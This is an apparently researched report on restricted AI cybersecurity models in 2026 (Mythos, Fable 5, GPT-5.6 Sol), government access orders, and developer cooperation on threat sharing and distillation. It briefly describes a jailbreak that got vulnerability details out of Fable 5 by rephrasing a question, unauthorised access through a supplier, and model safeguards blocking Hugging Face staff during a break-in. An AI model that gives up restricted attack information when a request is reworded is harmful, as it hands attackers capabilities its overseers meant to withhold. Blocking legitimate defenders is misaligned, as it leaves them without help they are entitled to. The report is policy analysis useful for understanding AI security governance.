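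Anthropic said that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, but some maintainers had too little time and asked it to send reports more slowly. Anthropic also could not check its own findings fast enough. *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that by October the company had found more than 29,000 possible flaws and manually reviewed about 6,000. The new service lets maintainers request a scan and check the results themselves, which moves some of the checking from Anthropic to volunteers.

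The quality of the findings is also in dispute. Outside firms had reviewed only about a sixth of them, and confirmed 94.2% of those. The 94.2% includes real flaws that someone had already reported, and others that maintainers do not intend to fix, such as a flaw in code that attackers can't normally reach.

Daniel Stenberg, the maintainer of curl, had a much worse experience. Anthropic sent him 45 reports, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). Of the 34 he had published by early November, he judged that 19 were not security flaws and 6 were real but minor. The other nine were still undecided. One project can't represent the hundreds that Anthropic contacted, but these reports took up Stenberg's time whether or not they were right.

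Claude also tended to overrate the severity of flaws. Among flaws that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way, according to Garrity. Of the flaws that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical, reviewers confirmed that severity for 62%, according to Anthropic's own May figures.

Repairs went faster where a company's own staff could make them. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it found in version 148 with Opus 4.6. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 flaws in its most important systems, 400 of them serious.

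But models on general release also helped. In three weeks, customers of Claude Security used the public Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws. OpenAI reported in April that its tool, Codex Security, had helped repair more than 3,000 serious flaws. Companies would therefore have repaired many flaws in 2026 without access to Mythos, and no one has published a count of the repairs that depended on it.

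### Unauthorised access

A few people outside the list of partners got access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it, according to a Bloomberg report that cited documents and a person familiar with the matter (Arab News, *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports*, 2026). Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a claim of unauthorised access through an outside supplier's computer systems. It said it had found no evidence of any effect on its core systems (The Next Web, *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*).

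According to Bloomberg, one member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group guessed the model's online location using information about Anthropic's earlier practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, a company that helps developers train AI. Fortune (2026) wrote on April 23 that the group reportedly still had access and had used the model regularly, but not for cyberattacks.

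If the report is right, the leak came through a supplier rather than an approved partner. Choosing customers carefully does not prevent this kind of leak. The people involved seem to have done no harm, but a criminal group could have used the same route, and defenders would then have had a much shorter head start than Anthropic intended.

### Who was left out

All eleven launch partners were American. Leicht describes security startups and allied governments searching for their names among the partners. The choice of partners also affected competition in the security industry, because CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks could use Mythos Preview to improve their products while most of their competitors could not.

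Organisations lobbied Anthropic for access for two months after the announcement, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers*. The June expansion met some of this demand and admitted organisations outside the United States. Anthropic said it intended to extend the project much further abroad.

The October programme was probably more useful to a small security company than the June expansion, because the company could apply instead of hoping to be chosen. But by then the company had gone six months without abilities that some of its competitors had, and it still had to pass Anthropic's checks. OpenAI opened its identity checks to individuals from the start, but it also kept its most permissive tools for a smaller group.

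### Was the restriction marketing?

VulnCheck's researcher wondered whether Glasswing was "more of an overhyped marketing campaign". The newsletter article *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* described the caution as possibly justified, but with "elements of a publicity stunt", and compared it with OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 in 2019. A third possibility is that Anthropic had too few chips to serve everyone. Each explanation predicts different prices, different partners and a different length of time before access widens.

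| | If the model was dangerous | If computing was scarce | If Anthropic wanted publicity | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | Cheap for important defenders | High until more chips arrive | Of little importance | High, but with $100 million in credits; 60% lower after nine weeks |
| Duration | Until safeguards work or rivals catch up | Until capacity grows | Until attention fades | Nine weeks for most abilities; over seven months so far for the riskiest |
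| Who gets in | Makers of widely used software | Whoever pays most | Famous names | Famous makers of widely used software, then utilities and hospitals |

A shortage of computing may be part of why Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview in April. The model cost five times as much as Opus 4.8, which would make sense if it needed far more computing, and Anthropic was short of chips that spring. But a shortage can't explain the later split between Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same model at the same price. A request should need about as much computing on either, and Anthropic sells that computing to anyone, restricting only what they can use it for.

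Publicity is harder to rule out. Anthropic published a 244-page description of a model that nobody could buy, and its launch partners were some of the best-known companies in the world. Those companies also make software that billions of people use, so the choice of partners fits the danger explanation equally well. The June expansion looks less like publicity, since Anthropic announced the 150 new members without naming them.

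*Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* argues that Anthropic had little to lose by waiting while its model was ahead of competitors. This was reasonable in early April. About two weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which came close to Mythos Preview in some British government security tests. Anthropic held back for nearly seven more weeks. By the earlier estimates for a fast-growing market, a nine-week delay costs about 31% of a model's lifetime income. Anthropic lost less than that if customers kept paying for its older models, but the delay was still an expensive way to get attention.

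Some of Anthropic's investors doubted that the warnings were good for business. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* cites a report in The Information that these investors wanted Dario Amodei, the chief executive, to talk less about AI's dangers. Another investor told Axios that the warnings were credible. Investors can misjudge what attracts customers, so their doubts are only weak evidence against the view that the warnings were marketing.

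VulnCheck also found that attackers had used only 2 of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws it could credit to Anthropic, and concluded that the danger had been exaggerated. But a successful head start would also result in few attacks, because maintainers usually fix a flaw before its details become public. The overly high severity ratings are better evidence of exaggeration. In April, Anthropic announced "thousands" of serious flaws when outside reviewers had checked only a small fraction of them.

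The Six Pixels commentary *"Too Dangerous To Release" Is Becoming The New AI Marketing Strategy* predicted in April that pressure to compete and earn money would soon end the restriction. Most of the model's abilities did go on sale in June, but in early December Anthropic still sold the most dangerous ones only to vetted users, long after April's publicity had faded.

Danger is therefore the best explanation for which abilities Anthropic restricted and for how long. But Anthropic must also have expected the publicity to help it, because a company that believes its model is dangerous still benefits when customers hear how powerful the model is.

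### Anthropic's revenue

While Mythos Preview was restricted, Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew by nearly 150%, from about $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $11.6 billion in the second. Growth slowed to 45% in the third quarter, when Fable 5 was on general release for most of the time.

Anthropic's revenue growth began before April, so it isn't good evidence that restricting the model helped sales or that releasing it hurt them. Revenue in the first quarter was running at nearly $19 billion a year, about twice the rate at the end of 2025. Businesses were rapidly adopting coding agents, and Anthropic was adding computing capacity to serve them.

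Glasswing itself cannot have brought in much revenue. Even if each of the roughly 50 original partners had paid $2 million in the second quarter, on top of its credits, the total would have been $100 million, less than 1% of Anthropic's revenue that quarter. Any larger effect on revenue must have come from sales of other products, for example if a company read about Mythos and then bought Opus for its programmers. Anthropic has published nothing that shows how often that happened.

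The slower third quarter also has several possible causes. The stronger competition from OpenAI and the objections to Anthropic's data rules described earlier may have contributed, as may the government's orders, which had interrupted sales of Fable 5. Growth of 150% a quarter would also have been hard for any company to sustain. Measuring the restriction's effect would require knowing what Anthropic would have earned if it had released Mythos Preview generally in April, and no other developer was similar enough to serve as a comparison.

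## What changes when a government decides who gets access?

When Anthropic held back Mythos Preview in April, its rivals could keep selling their own models. A government can make the rivals wait too. In the earlier example of two developers, waiting twelve weeks cost a developer $2 billion if it waited alone but only $0.2 billion if both waited. A law that makes both wait therefore removes most of the loss, and neither developer has to trust the other to hold back.

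How much a developer benefits depends on who else has to wait. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a developer that goes a year without better models loses 87% of its share if it stops alone, and 41% if every developer of closed models stops. Spreading these losses evenly over the year gives a rough estimate of the loss from a 30-day wait.

| Who waits 30 days | Part of its market share that a waiting developer loses |
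|---|---|
| One developer alone | 15% |
| Every developer of closed models | 4% |
| Every developer, including those that publish weights | Almost none |

The case in the middle row is close to a rule that covers only American companies, because most leading closed models are American and the best open-weight models are Chinese.

An order against one company helps its rivals. In the two-developer example, the developer that can still sell earns $7 billion instead of $5 billion, so it has a reason to draw the government's attention to the other. A rule that covers only models above a certain level of ability can have a similar effect. If the leader is three weeks ahead and has to wait 30 days, a rival whose model falls just below the threshold will reach customers first.

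### The executive order of June 2

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, gave federal agencies 60 days to design a classified test of how well AI models can attack computers (White House, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American electronic intelligence service, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, and can work with officials to choose those partners.

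This is all voluntary, and the order rules out using that section to create a mandatory licence for new models. According to Tom's Hardware, an early draft would have made the vetting mandatory, and Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) reports that a previous version allowed 90 days for the review. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, cites a Politico report describing three camps in the administration. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, wanted tighter limits because foreign adversaries might turn models like Mythos into weapons. The investor David Sacks, a Trump adviser, put innovation first, and a third group favoured the voluntary early review that Trump eventually chose.

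The public can wait longer than 30 days for a model. Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* points out that the government's 30 days come before the developer's trusted partners get the model, and the public usually gets it after them. If only the partners had it for the next nine weeks, as happened with Mythos Preview, general release would come about 13 weeks late. In a fast-growing market, a developer that was the only one delayed would lose about 42% of the model's lifetime revenue. But the government can test a model while the developer does its own final checks. If those checks would have taken three weeks anyway, a 30-day review adds only nine days.

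### Anthropic's models go offline

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used a much stronger power when it told Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The law firm Greenberg Traurig describes this as the first known American use of export controls of this kind. The executive order's clause against mandatory licensing did not prevent this, because the clause limits only its own section of the order and the department was using separate powers.

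Anthropic received the directive at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, three days after releasing the two models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company had to turn them off for every customer to be sure of complying. It presumably had no quick way to check the nationality of everyone using the models through other companies' software. Its older models, including Opus 4.8, remained available.

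The directive reportedly followed a warning from Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors. The risk analysis firm RANE (2026) reports that Amazon gave the administration details of a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards, and that the White House worried about Chinese access to Mythos 5. *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) summarises media accounts in which Amazon's researchers got information about software flaws out of Fable 5 just by rephrasing a question. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underneath, so anyone who gets past Fable's safeguards gets some of what Anthropic reserves for Mythos users.

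Amazon's motives are hard to judge. It had invested about $8 billion in Anthropic and committed up to $25 billion more, so it stood to lose from the shutdown. But it also develops its own models and sells those of Anthropic's rivals. An analyst told Roytburg that a setback for the leading developer does Amazon little harm, since Amazon is behind in AI development. Some reports suggest that Amazon went to Anthropic before it went to the White House, which would fit a sincere warning better than an attempt to hurt a competitor.

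Anthropic said that the government's letter gave no details of the danger. The company had seen a demonstration in which the technique found a few minor flaws that were already known, and said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". It did not object to the government having the power to block unsafe models, but wanted Congress to create a transparent process for doing so, based on technical facts.

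### OpenAI's limited preview

While Anthropic's two models were offline, OpenAI was preparing GPT-5.6 Sol. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* reports that two White House offices asked the company to release the model first to a small group of government-approved partners. It was the first time the US government had asked an American developer to restrict a model before its release. Axios' source said the offices asked because of the model's "Mythos-like" capability, and that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wanted every relevant part of the government to have tested it.

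OpenAI announced the preview on June 26 and wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it had shared the participants' names with the government. Bloomberg described a tighter arrangement in which officials approved access customer by customer, according to The Next Web (2026). ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026) reports that roughly 20 customers were approved.

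OpenAI agreed to the arrangement but did not want this kind of process to become "the long-term default", because such a process kept the best tools from ordinary users, businesses and defenders. It called the preview the best way to get to a wider release within weeks. Anthropic's models were already offline, so OpenAI had good reason to think that refusing might delay the release longer.

OpenAI's own tests gave the government some reason for caution. On ExploitBench, Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview while producing about a third as many tokens. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, it found flaws and some components of an attack but did not build a complete working attack by itself.

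| Model | Restriction began | Customers with access | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | June 12 | None | Returned on a limited basis after talks with the Commerce Department |
| Fable 5 | June 12 | None | Still offline on June 26, but on sale for most of the third quarter |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 26 | About 20 | OpenAI planned general release within weeks, and by September was selling a stronger model to the public |

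Mythos 5 came back after Lutnick wrote that Anthropic's work with the government had "yielded significant progress", according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*. Anthropic and the government negotiated its return without a public test for the model to pass, so other developers could not learn from the case what would satisfy the government.

OpenAI's preview made the government's treatment of the two companies somewhat more equal. In the two weeks before the preview, Anthropic's newest models were offline while OpenAI kept selling GPT-5.5. By the earlier estimates for a fast-growing market, delaying one developer's model by two weeks costs about 8% of the model's lifetime revenue. OpenAI also knew about its restriction before launch and could plan for it, while Anthropic had to withdraw products that customers had started to use.

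### The security case and its critics

The government had good reasons not to leave the decision to developers. A developer bears only part of the harm from an attack, and it loses money every week it holds a model back. Anthropic had warned in April that Mythos could find dangerous flaws. In its June statement, it accepted that someone would probably find a jailbreak that defeated most of Fable's safeguards. Even Sacks, who accused Anthropic's chief executive of alarming Washington, said there was "some truth" in the warning.

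These reasons are stronger for testing a model before release than for withdrawing it afterwards because of one jailbreak. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook who now works for the AI security company Corridor, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research. He told reporters that he had found no risks beyond those posed by other public models, including Chinese ones. Dozens of security executives signed a letter he organised describing the disputed ability as a normal feature of any model that can write secure code. One of them, Chris Wysopal of the security company Veracode, told Roytburg that taking the models offline hurts defenders as well as attackers.

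The critics' argument is strong if the jailbreak did only what Anthropic described. Weaker models could already spot flaws like those, so blocking Fable 5 would have prevented little harm. The argument would be much less convincing if the jailbreak also helped people build working attacks. The government has not published its evidence, so outsiders can't rule out that it knew of something worse.

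The Pentagon's comments made the directive look less like a neutral safety measure. Two days after it, Hegseth wrote that "every passing day" proved his department right to have expelled Anthropic during an earlier dispute over military uses of AI. His remark doesn't show why the Commerce Department acted, but a government could use this much discretion to punish a company it dislikes. Tom's Hardware reported that Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, raised a similar worry about officials helping to choose a model's first users.

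Investors objected mostly to the unpredictability. The venture capitalist Paul Kedrosky called the restrictions "hugely bearish" for AI companies. Mark Pincus, who has invested in both Anthropic and OpenAI, told Axios that he supports clear regulation but that it is hard to build "when there's a moving target". Investors can estimate the cost of a fixed 30-day wait, but not of an order that may arrive without warning and has no end date.

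Sacks and Stamos both argued that the restrictions would help China. Whether they would depends on how long they last. In June, AISI found a lead of four to seven months in computer security, and a 30-day wait would give up between a seventh and a quarter of that lead. If every new model waited the same 30 days, each would arrive a month later than planned and the loss would not grow. An open-ended suspension could use up the whole lead.

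### Did customers leave?

Use of Chinese models on OpenRouter rose sharply in the weeks around the restrictions, and several reached the top of its rankings. Axios attributes this to customers trying to cut costs. Cheaper models had been gaining share for months before the suspension, which supports that explanation. A better test of the suspension's effect would compare the change in Anthropic's weekly use from just before to just after June 12 with the change for developers the directive did not affect.

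The immediate effect may have been small. Customers who lost Fable 5 could go back to Opus 4.8 at half the price, so Anthropic could keep them as customers while earning less from them. Those who had used Fable 5 for only three days also had little time to come to depend on it.

Foreign customers may react more slowly. The analyst David Linthicum told Roytburg that they may drift towards suppliers in their own countries, though he thought Europe had no real alternative. A European bank that uses an American model through an API now knows that Washington can cut off its access overnight. Nobody can turn off a Chinese model that the bank has downloaded and runs on its own computers.

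### The testing process in December 2026

The administration finished its voluntary testing framework by its deadline at the start of August. The framework measures models' hacking abilities, and a White House official would not immediately say how the government would score or report the results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). The White House also declined to say who had seen the framework or when companies would use it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). It had still not published the framework by September 10 (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

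Some secrecy makes sense, because a published hacking test would help developers train their models to pass it and might help attackers. But the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the threshold and decides which models cross it, with no outside check. There are also no public criteria for becoming a trusted partner. The article proposes that independent research centres with security clearance assess the models, while officials still make the final decision.

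CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, has separate voluntary agreements with major developers to test models before release for dangers involving biology, chemical weapons and computer security, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The June order gave CAISI no role, Axios reports, and the order's classified test covers only computer attacks. A model that was dangerous in biology but mediocre at hacking could therefore fall outside the order's process.

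No federal law requires a developer to take part in either programme, but a legal analysis on Mondaq suggests that the June framework may be close to mandatory in practice, because a company that stays out risks damage to its reputation and closer scrutiny on national security grounds. Suppose a 30-day wait costs a developer $0.8 billion on a $5 billion model, and an order taking the model offline for twelve weeks would cost it $1.95 billion. Joining would be worthwhile if refusing raised the chance of such an order by more than about 40 percentage points. If the developer's rivals were waiting too, a much smaller increase would be enough.

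Congress has not replaced this informal pressure with a law. In September, senators were negotiating a bill that would have let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*), but the talks had stalled by the end of the month (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). A Republican objection also blocked an AI safety bill that Senator Mark Warner was promoting (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

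The White House instead obtained promises from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which signed its Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, according to *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reported that the administration was also considering whether to give the accord legal force.

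Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that under deadlines the signatories agreed to on December 3, each company will set up an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by December 31. Minimum standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027. The promises are still voluntary, the auditors have no set date to finish, and none of the deadlines requires a company to delay a model.

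The demands are therefore unequal even among American developers. Under the June framework, developers are asked to wait only if their models cross a secret threshold, and Microsoft and Amazon are not among the accord's six signatories. Chinese developers have signed nothing. Washington could try to stop American cloud companies from hosting Chinese models, but it can't recall weights people have already downloaded.

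## When do rival developers cooperate on defence?

Developers sometimes cooperate on defence without a government order. Google, Microsoft and Amazon sell AI models that compete with Claude, yet all three joined Anthropic's Project Glasswing in April 2026. OpenAI was not among the launch partners.

The three companies also rent computing power to Anthropic and keep a share of what customers pay for Claude through their cloud marketplaces. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $5 billion. All three make software that an attacker with a model like Mythos could break into.

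On the day of the launch, Google Cloud offered Mythos Preview to selected customers. In *Claude Mythos Preview*, Gerstenhaber (2026) presents this as part of Google's commitment to give customers access to other leading developers' models. Google still earned money if a customer chose Mythos over its own Gemini. It could also use Mythos to make its Chrome browser and Android phones safer.

OpenAI had much less to gain because it doesn't resell Claude, own part of Anthropic, or make an operating system that banks and hospitals run. Anthropic had little reason to give its closest competitor early access to its best model. OpenAI may also have preferred to stay out because it had been running its own programme for defenders since February.

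### Five conditions for cooperation

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, describe five conditions that make rival developers more likely to cooperate. In their model, each of two companies can cooperate by developing AI responsibly, or defect by cutting back on safety to move faster.

Let a be what a company earns if both cooperate, b what it earns if it cooperates and the other defects, c what it earns if it defects and the other cooperates, and d what it earns if both defect. If p is the probability that the other will cooperate, cooperating pays when

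p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d.

This formula applies to the earlier example of two developers with dangerous models. When an early release would cost each of them $3 billion in expected harm, a is 4.8, b is 0, c is 4 and d is 2, in billions of dollars. A developer then has to be 71% sure that its rival will wait. The table shows how that figure falls when one payoff changes by $1 billion.

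| Condition | Change in the example | How sure the developer must be |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | None | 71% |
| Larger shared gains | a rises to 5.8 | 53% |
| Less exposure if the other defects | b rises to 1 | 56% |
| Less advantage from defecting | c falls to 3 | 53% |
| Larger shared losses | d falls to 1 | 56% |

The remaining condition is trust, which is p. Askell and colleagues point out that trust can build on itself, because a company that shows more trust gives the other a reason to return it. Distrust spreads in the same way. They therefore suggest that companies open up to each other gradually, so that neither has much to gain by cheating at any one step.

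Companies can cooperate on safety in this way and still compete on everything else. How easily they can cooperate depends on what they are trying to do together.

| | Repairing common software | Sharing threat information | Testing each other's models | Acting against distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust needed | Little, since a repair usually helps whoever makes it | Moderate, since nobody can see what a rival leaves out | High if the models are unreleased | Moderate, since every leading developer has to take part |
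| Shared gains | Fewer break-ins | Earlier warning of attacks | Fewer missed dangers | Fewer cheap copies |
| Exposure if a rival defects | Paying for repairs that others use free | Revealing one's own weaknesses | Bad publicity and leaked plans | Revealing how one catches copiers |
| Advantage from defecting | Saving the cost of repairs | Reading others' reports and sending none | Advertising a rival's failures | Keeping the copiers' fees |
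| Shared losses without cooperation | Attacks on software that everyone runs | The same trick works on several models | Dangers come to light after release | Everyone loses customers to copies |

### Repairing common software

A company that repairs its own product benefits even if its rivals do nothing. Much of Glasswing's work consisted of such repairs, which helps explain why competitors could join without trusting each other much.

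Repairing software that everyone shares is a little harder. Suppose a flaw in an open-source program would cost Amazon, Google and Microsoft $3 million each. If finding and repairing it costs $2 million, any one of them would gain by paying for the work alone. If it costs $6 million, none would gain by paying alone, even though the repair would save them $9 million in total. A model that finds flaws cheaply can lower the cost enough for one company to gain by paying for the repair itself. Anthropic reduced the cost further by initially giving its partners free use of the model.

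In *Introducing Project Glasswing*, Zemlin calls the present "the most dangerous period" because attackers might gain a significant advantage while the industry adjusts to AI. Zemlin runs the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software and works with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. OpenAI presumably uses some of the same open-source programs as the Glasswing partners. If so, it benefits from their repairs without being a member, so it had even less to lose by staying out.

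Glasswing's partners agreed to use Mythos Preview for defensive work and share what they learned, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic promised to share its own lessons with the rest of the industry. But the partners used the model through an API or a cloud service, so Google's engineers could query it without seeing its weights or how Anthropic had trained it. The partners also had good reason to keep secret any unrepaired flaws in their own products, since a leak would help attackers.

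### Sharing threat information

A jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on another's, so a developer that is warned about it can fix its own safeguards before anyone uses the jailbreak on its model. Developers share such warnings mainly through the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined later.

In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* reported that every member had signed a voluntary agreement to share information. The Forum had spent a year working out with members' experts and lawyers what the companies could tell each other. Members can report attempts to break into a developer's systems, weaknesses in a model such as a new jailbreak, and model abilities that could do large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons. Before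 the agreement, the Forum had arranged for researchers at other members to hear about jailbreaks that Anthropic was publishing and about OpenAI's reports on misuse.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* (February 2026) reports that members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks, security weaknesses and improved safety procedures. The Forum used some of this material to write guidance and build test data for requests that could serve either legitimate research or an attack. It planned to share some tools only privately, because publishing them would help attackers.

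The agreement also restricts members to using the information for safety purposes. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, these include detecting threats, testing models, strengthening safeguards and training models to close known safety gaps. The agreement does not cover training methods, prices or release dates. This makes sharing less risky, because a rival that breaks the rules learns about a jailbreak rather than the next product. The limits are probably hard to enforce, though, because an engineer who learns why a rival's safeguard failed will remember it when designing a product.

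The Forum reports that the exchange led to "concrete safety and security improvements" at member companies, but does not say how many warnings members sent or how quickly. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, notes that there are very few public details about how the exchange works. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether some members mostly read the others' reports, or whether companies leave out their most embarrassing failures. The Forum warns that companies will share less if they fear fines, lawsuits or helping their competitors.

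The Forum's membership also limits cooperation. SpaceXAI, Moonshot and Z.ai don't belong to it, so an attacker whose jailbreak stops working on Claude and ChatGPT can try it on those three companies' models. In February the Forum said it intended to try sharing information with other frontier developers.

During the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, its staff asked American models for help, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests. Hugging Face is not a member of the Forum, which had advised companies two months earlier to build relationships with outside parties before an incident. If American developers had already verified Hugging Face as a defender, its staff might have been able to use their models.

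The largest developers seem to have cooperated more closely afterwards. On September 15, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). He compared this with airlines helping one another on safety. The timing suggests that the break-in may have helped start these talks, but Lehane didn't present them as a response to it and said little about what the companies were exchanging.

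### Testing each other's models

A developer's own tests can miss a danger that another company's tests would find. Suppose two companies' tests each miss 20% of dangerous behaviours. If the tests fail independently, only 4% of those behaviours get past both. The real gain is smaller, because developers use similar methods and so miss some of the same behaviours.

In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's models. Felstead describes the exercise as partly a demonstration that rivals can work together on safety, but notes that its main weakness was that each company tested only models the other had already released.

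That limit also made the exercise easy to agree to. Neither company had to hand over an unreleased model, its weights or its training data, and each could have bought access to the other's public models anyway, so taking part revealed little. If one had advertised the other's bad results, the other could have done the same.

Testing a model before release would prevent more harm than testing it afterwards, because the developer could still fix or cancel it. But it would also require much more trust. A rival that tests an unreleased model learns what its developer can do and roughly when the product will arrive, and can bring forward its own launch. An outside evaluator can do much of the same testing and has no competing product. This may be why OpenAI and Anthropic promised in September to admit evaluators rather than each other's staff.

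### Acting against distillation

The leading developers have a strong shared interest in stopping other companies from copying their models. In testimony to the US Senate in April, Toner (2026) summarised reports from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic of copying by Chinese companies. Anthropic's report, the most detailed, described DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax using more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude.

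That is an average of about 670 exchanges per account, which an ordinary busy customer could easily produce. A developer has to notice that thousands of accounts belong together. This is harder if the copier spreads its requests across several developers, since each then sees only part of the pattern. If the developers compare signs such as payment details or similar prompts, they can recognise a group of accounts that none of them would notice alone.

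On April 6, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three companies were sharing information through the Frontier Model Forum to detect attempts to copy their models. The Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* had warned in February that a copier can reproduce a model's main abilities without its safety measures. The Forum excluded authorised distillation from this warning, since developers use it to make smaller and cheaper versions of their models.

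Several of the five conditions favour this kind of cooperation. All three companies lose customers to cheap copies, and a developer that secretly kept serving copiers would earn little from it. By the earlier estimate, 100 billion tokens of copied text would bring in only about $4 million. But cooperation is difficult because a copier needs only one good model to learn from. If Anthropic and OpenAI block it and Google doesn't, it can learn from Gemini and then compete with all three.

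Developers would want to stop distillation even if the copies were harmless, so their cooperation against it is weak evidence that they would work together when safety costs them money. Chris Meserole, the Forum's director, told Congress in June that copying also creates a security problem, because criminals can use an openly published copy with no safeguards to stop them (Meserole 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). He asked for clear guidance on what competition law lets companies share, and said guidance on distillation would be especially valuable.

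### What competition law allows

In American competition law, known as antitrust law, the most important rule for cooperation is Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits for competition against the harm. Whatever the companies' reasons, courts automatically condemn a few kinds of agreement, including those to fix prices, divide up customers or limit how much the companies produce or sell.

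Suppose Anthropic tells OpenAI that a certain series of prompts defeats its safeguards on biology. The message doesn't help either company raise prices or sell less, and both can use it to improve their products. Felstead thinks that most safety cooperation of this kind is unlikely to raise serious legal problems, and that courts would probably uphold it under the rule of reason.

The same meeting becomes risky if the developers discuss business plans. If two developers agree that one will sell to companies and the other to consumers, they are dividing the market, even if they do it to avoid a race. They also can't agree on a minimum price for their safest models, even to fund safety research. Just sharing planned prices or release dates can help them compete less, so the Forum's narrow list of topics protects its members legally as well as commercially.

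The law is less clear on whether developers can act together against companies that copy their models through distillation. Sharing technical signs of distillation looks much like sharing other threat information. But if developers agreed to refuse service to a particular company, that company could accuse them of an illegal boycott. They run less legal risk if they share the signs and each decides separately whose accounts to close.

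Under the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, private companies do not break antitrust law by exchanging information about cyber threats, or helping one another to prevent or investigate them, for security purposes. This exemption would probably cover a warning about hackers trying to steal a model's weights, but it would not cover a warning that a model can help to design a biological virus, because that has nothing to do with computer security.

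The law also excludes conduct that only breaks consumer terms of service. Toner says all three American developers treated distillation as a breach of their terms, so it is uncertain how far the law protects them when they share information about it.

The law expired at the end of September 2025, and Congress revived it that November for less than three months. Such short extensions make it hard for companies to plan, because their lawyers have to check that the law's protection is still in force before each new arrangement.

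### Can developers agree to pause?

An agreement to delay models is much legally riskier than an exchange of warnings, because it directly limits what customers can buy. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) examines a proposal by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Under their scheme, developers test each new model for dangerous abilities. If a model fails, its developer stops work on it, and other developers stop work on similar models. They investigate the danger, add protections and continue only when the model meets agreed safety standards.

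Alaga and Schuett describe four versions, and Felstead assesses the legal risk of each.

| Version | What the developers promise | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pause | Nothing, though the public may press them to stop | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | They promise each other to stop when a model fails | High, because a court could condemn it automatically |
| Shared auditor | Each promises the same outside auditor to stop when told | Uncertain, because one company's failure still stops the others |
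| Pause required by law | Nothing to each other | None, because they are obeying the law |

An informal pause carries little legal risk, but it is also the kind least likely to work. In 2023, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, asked all developers to pause for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no developer paused. Felstead thinks none could be confident that the others would follow. Developers would trust a pause more if it included firm promises, checks and penalties, but a court would look for the same things as proof of an illegal agreement.

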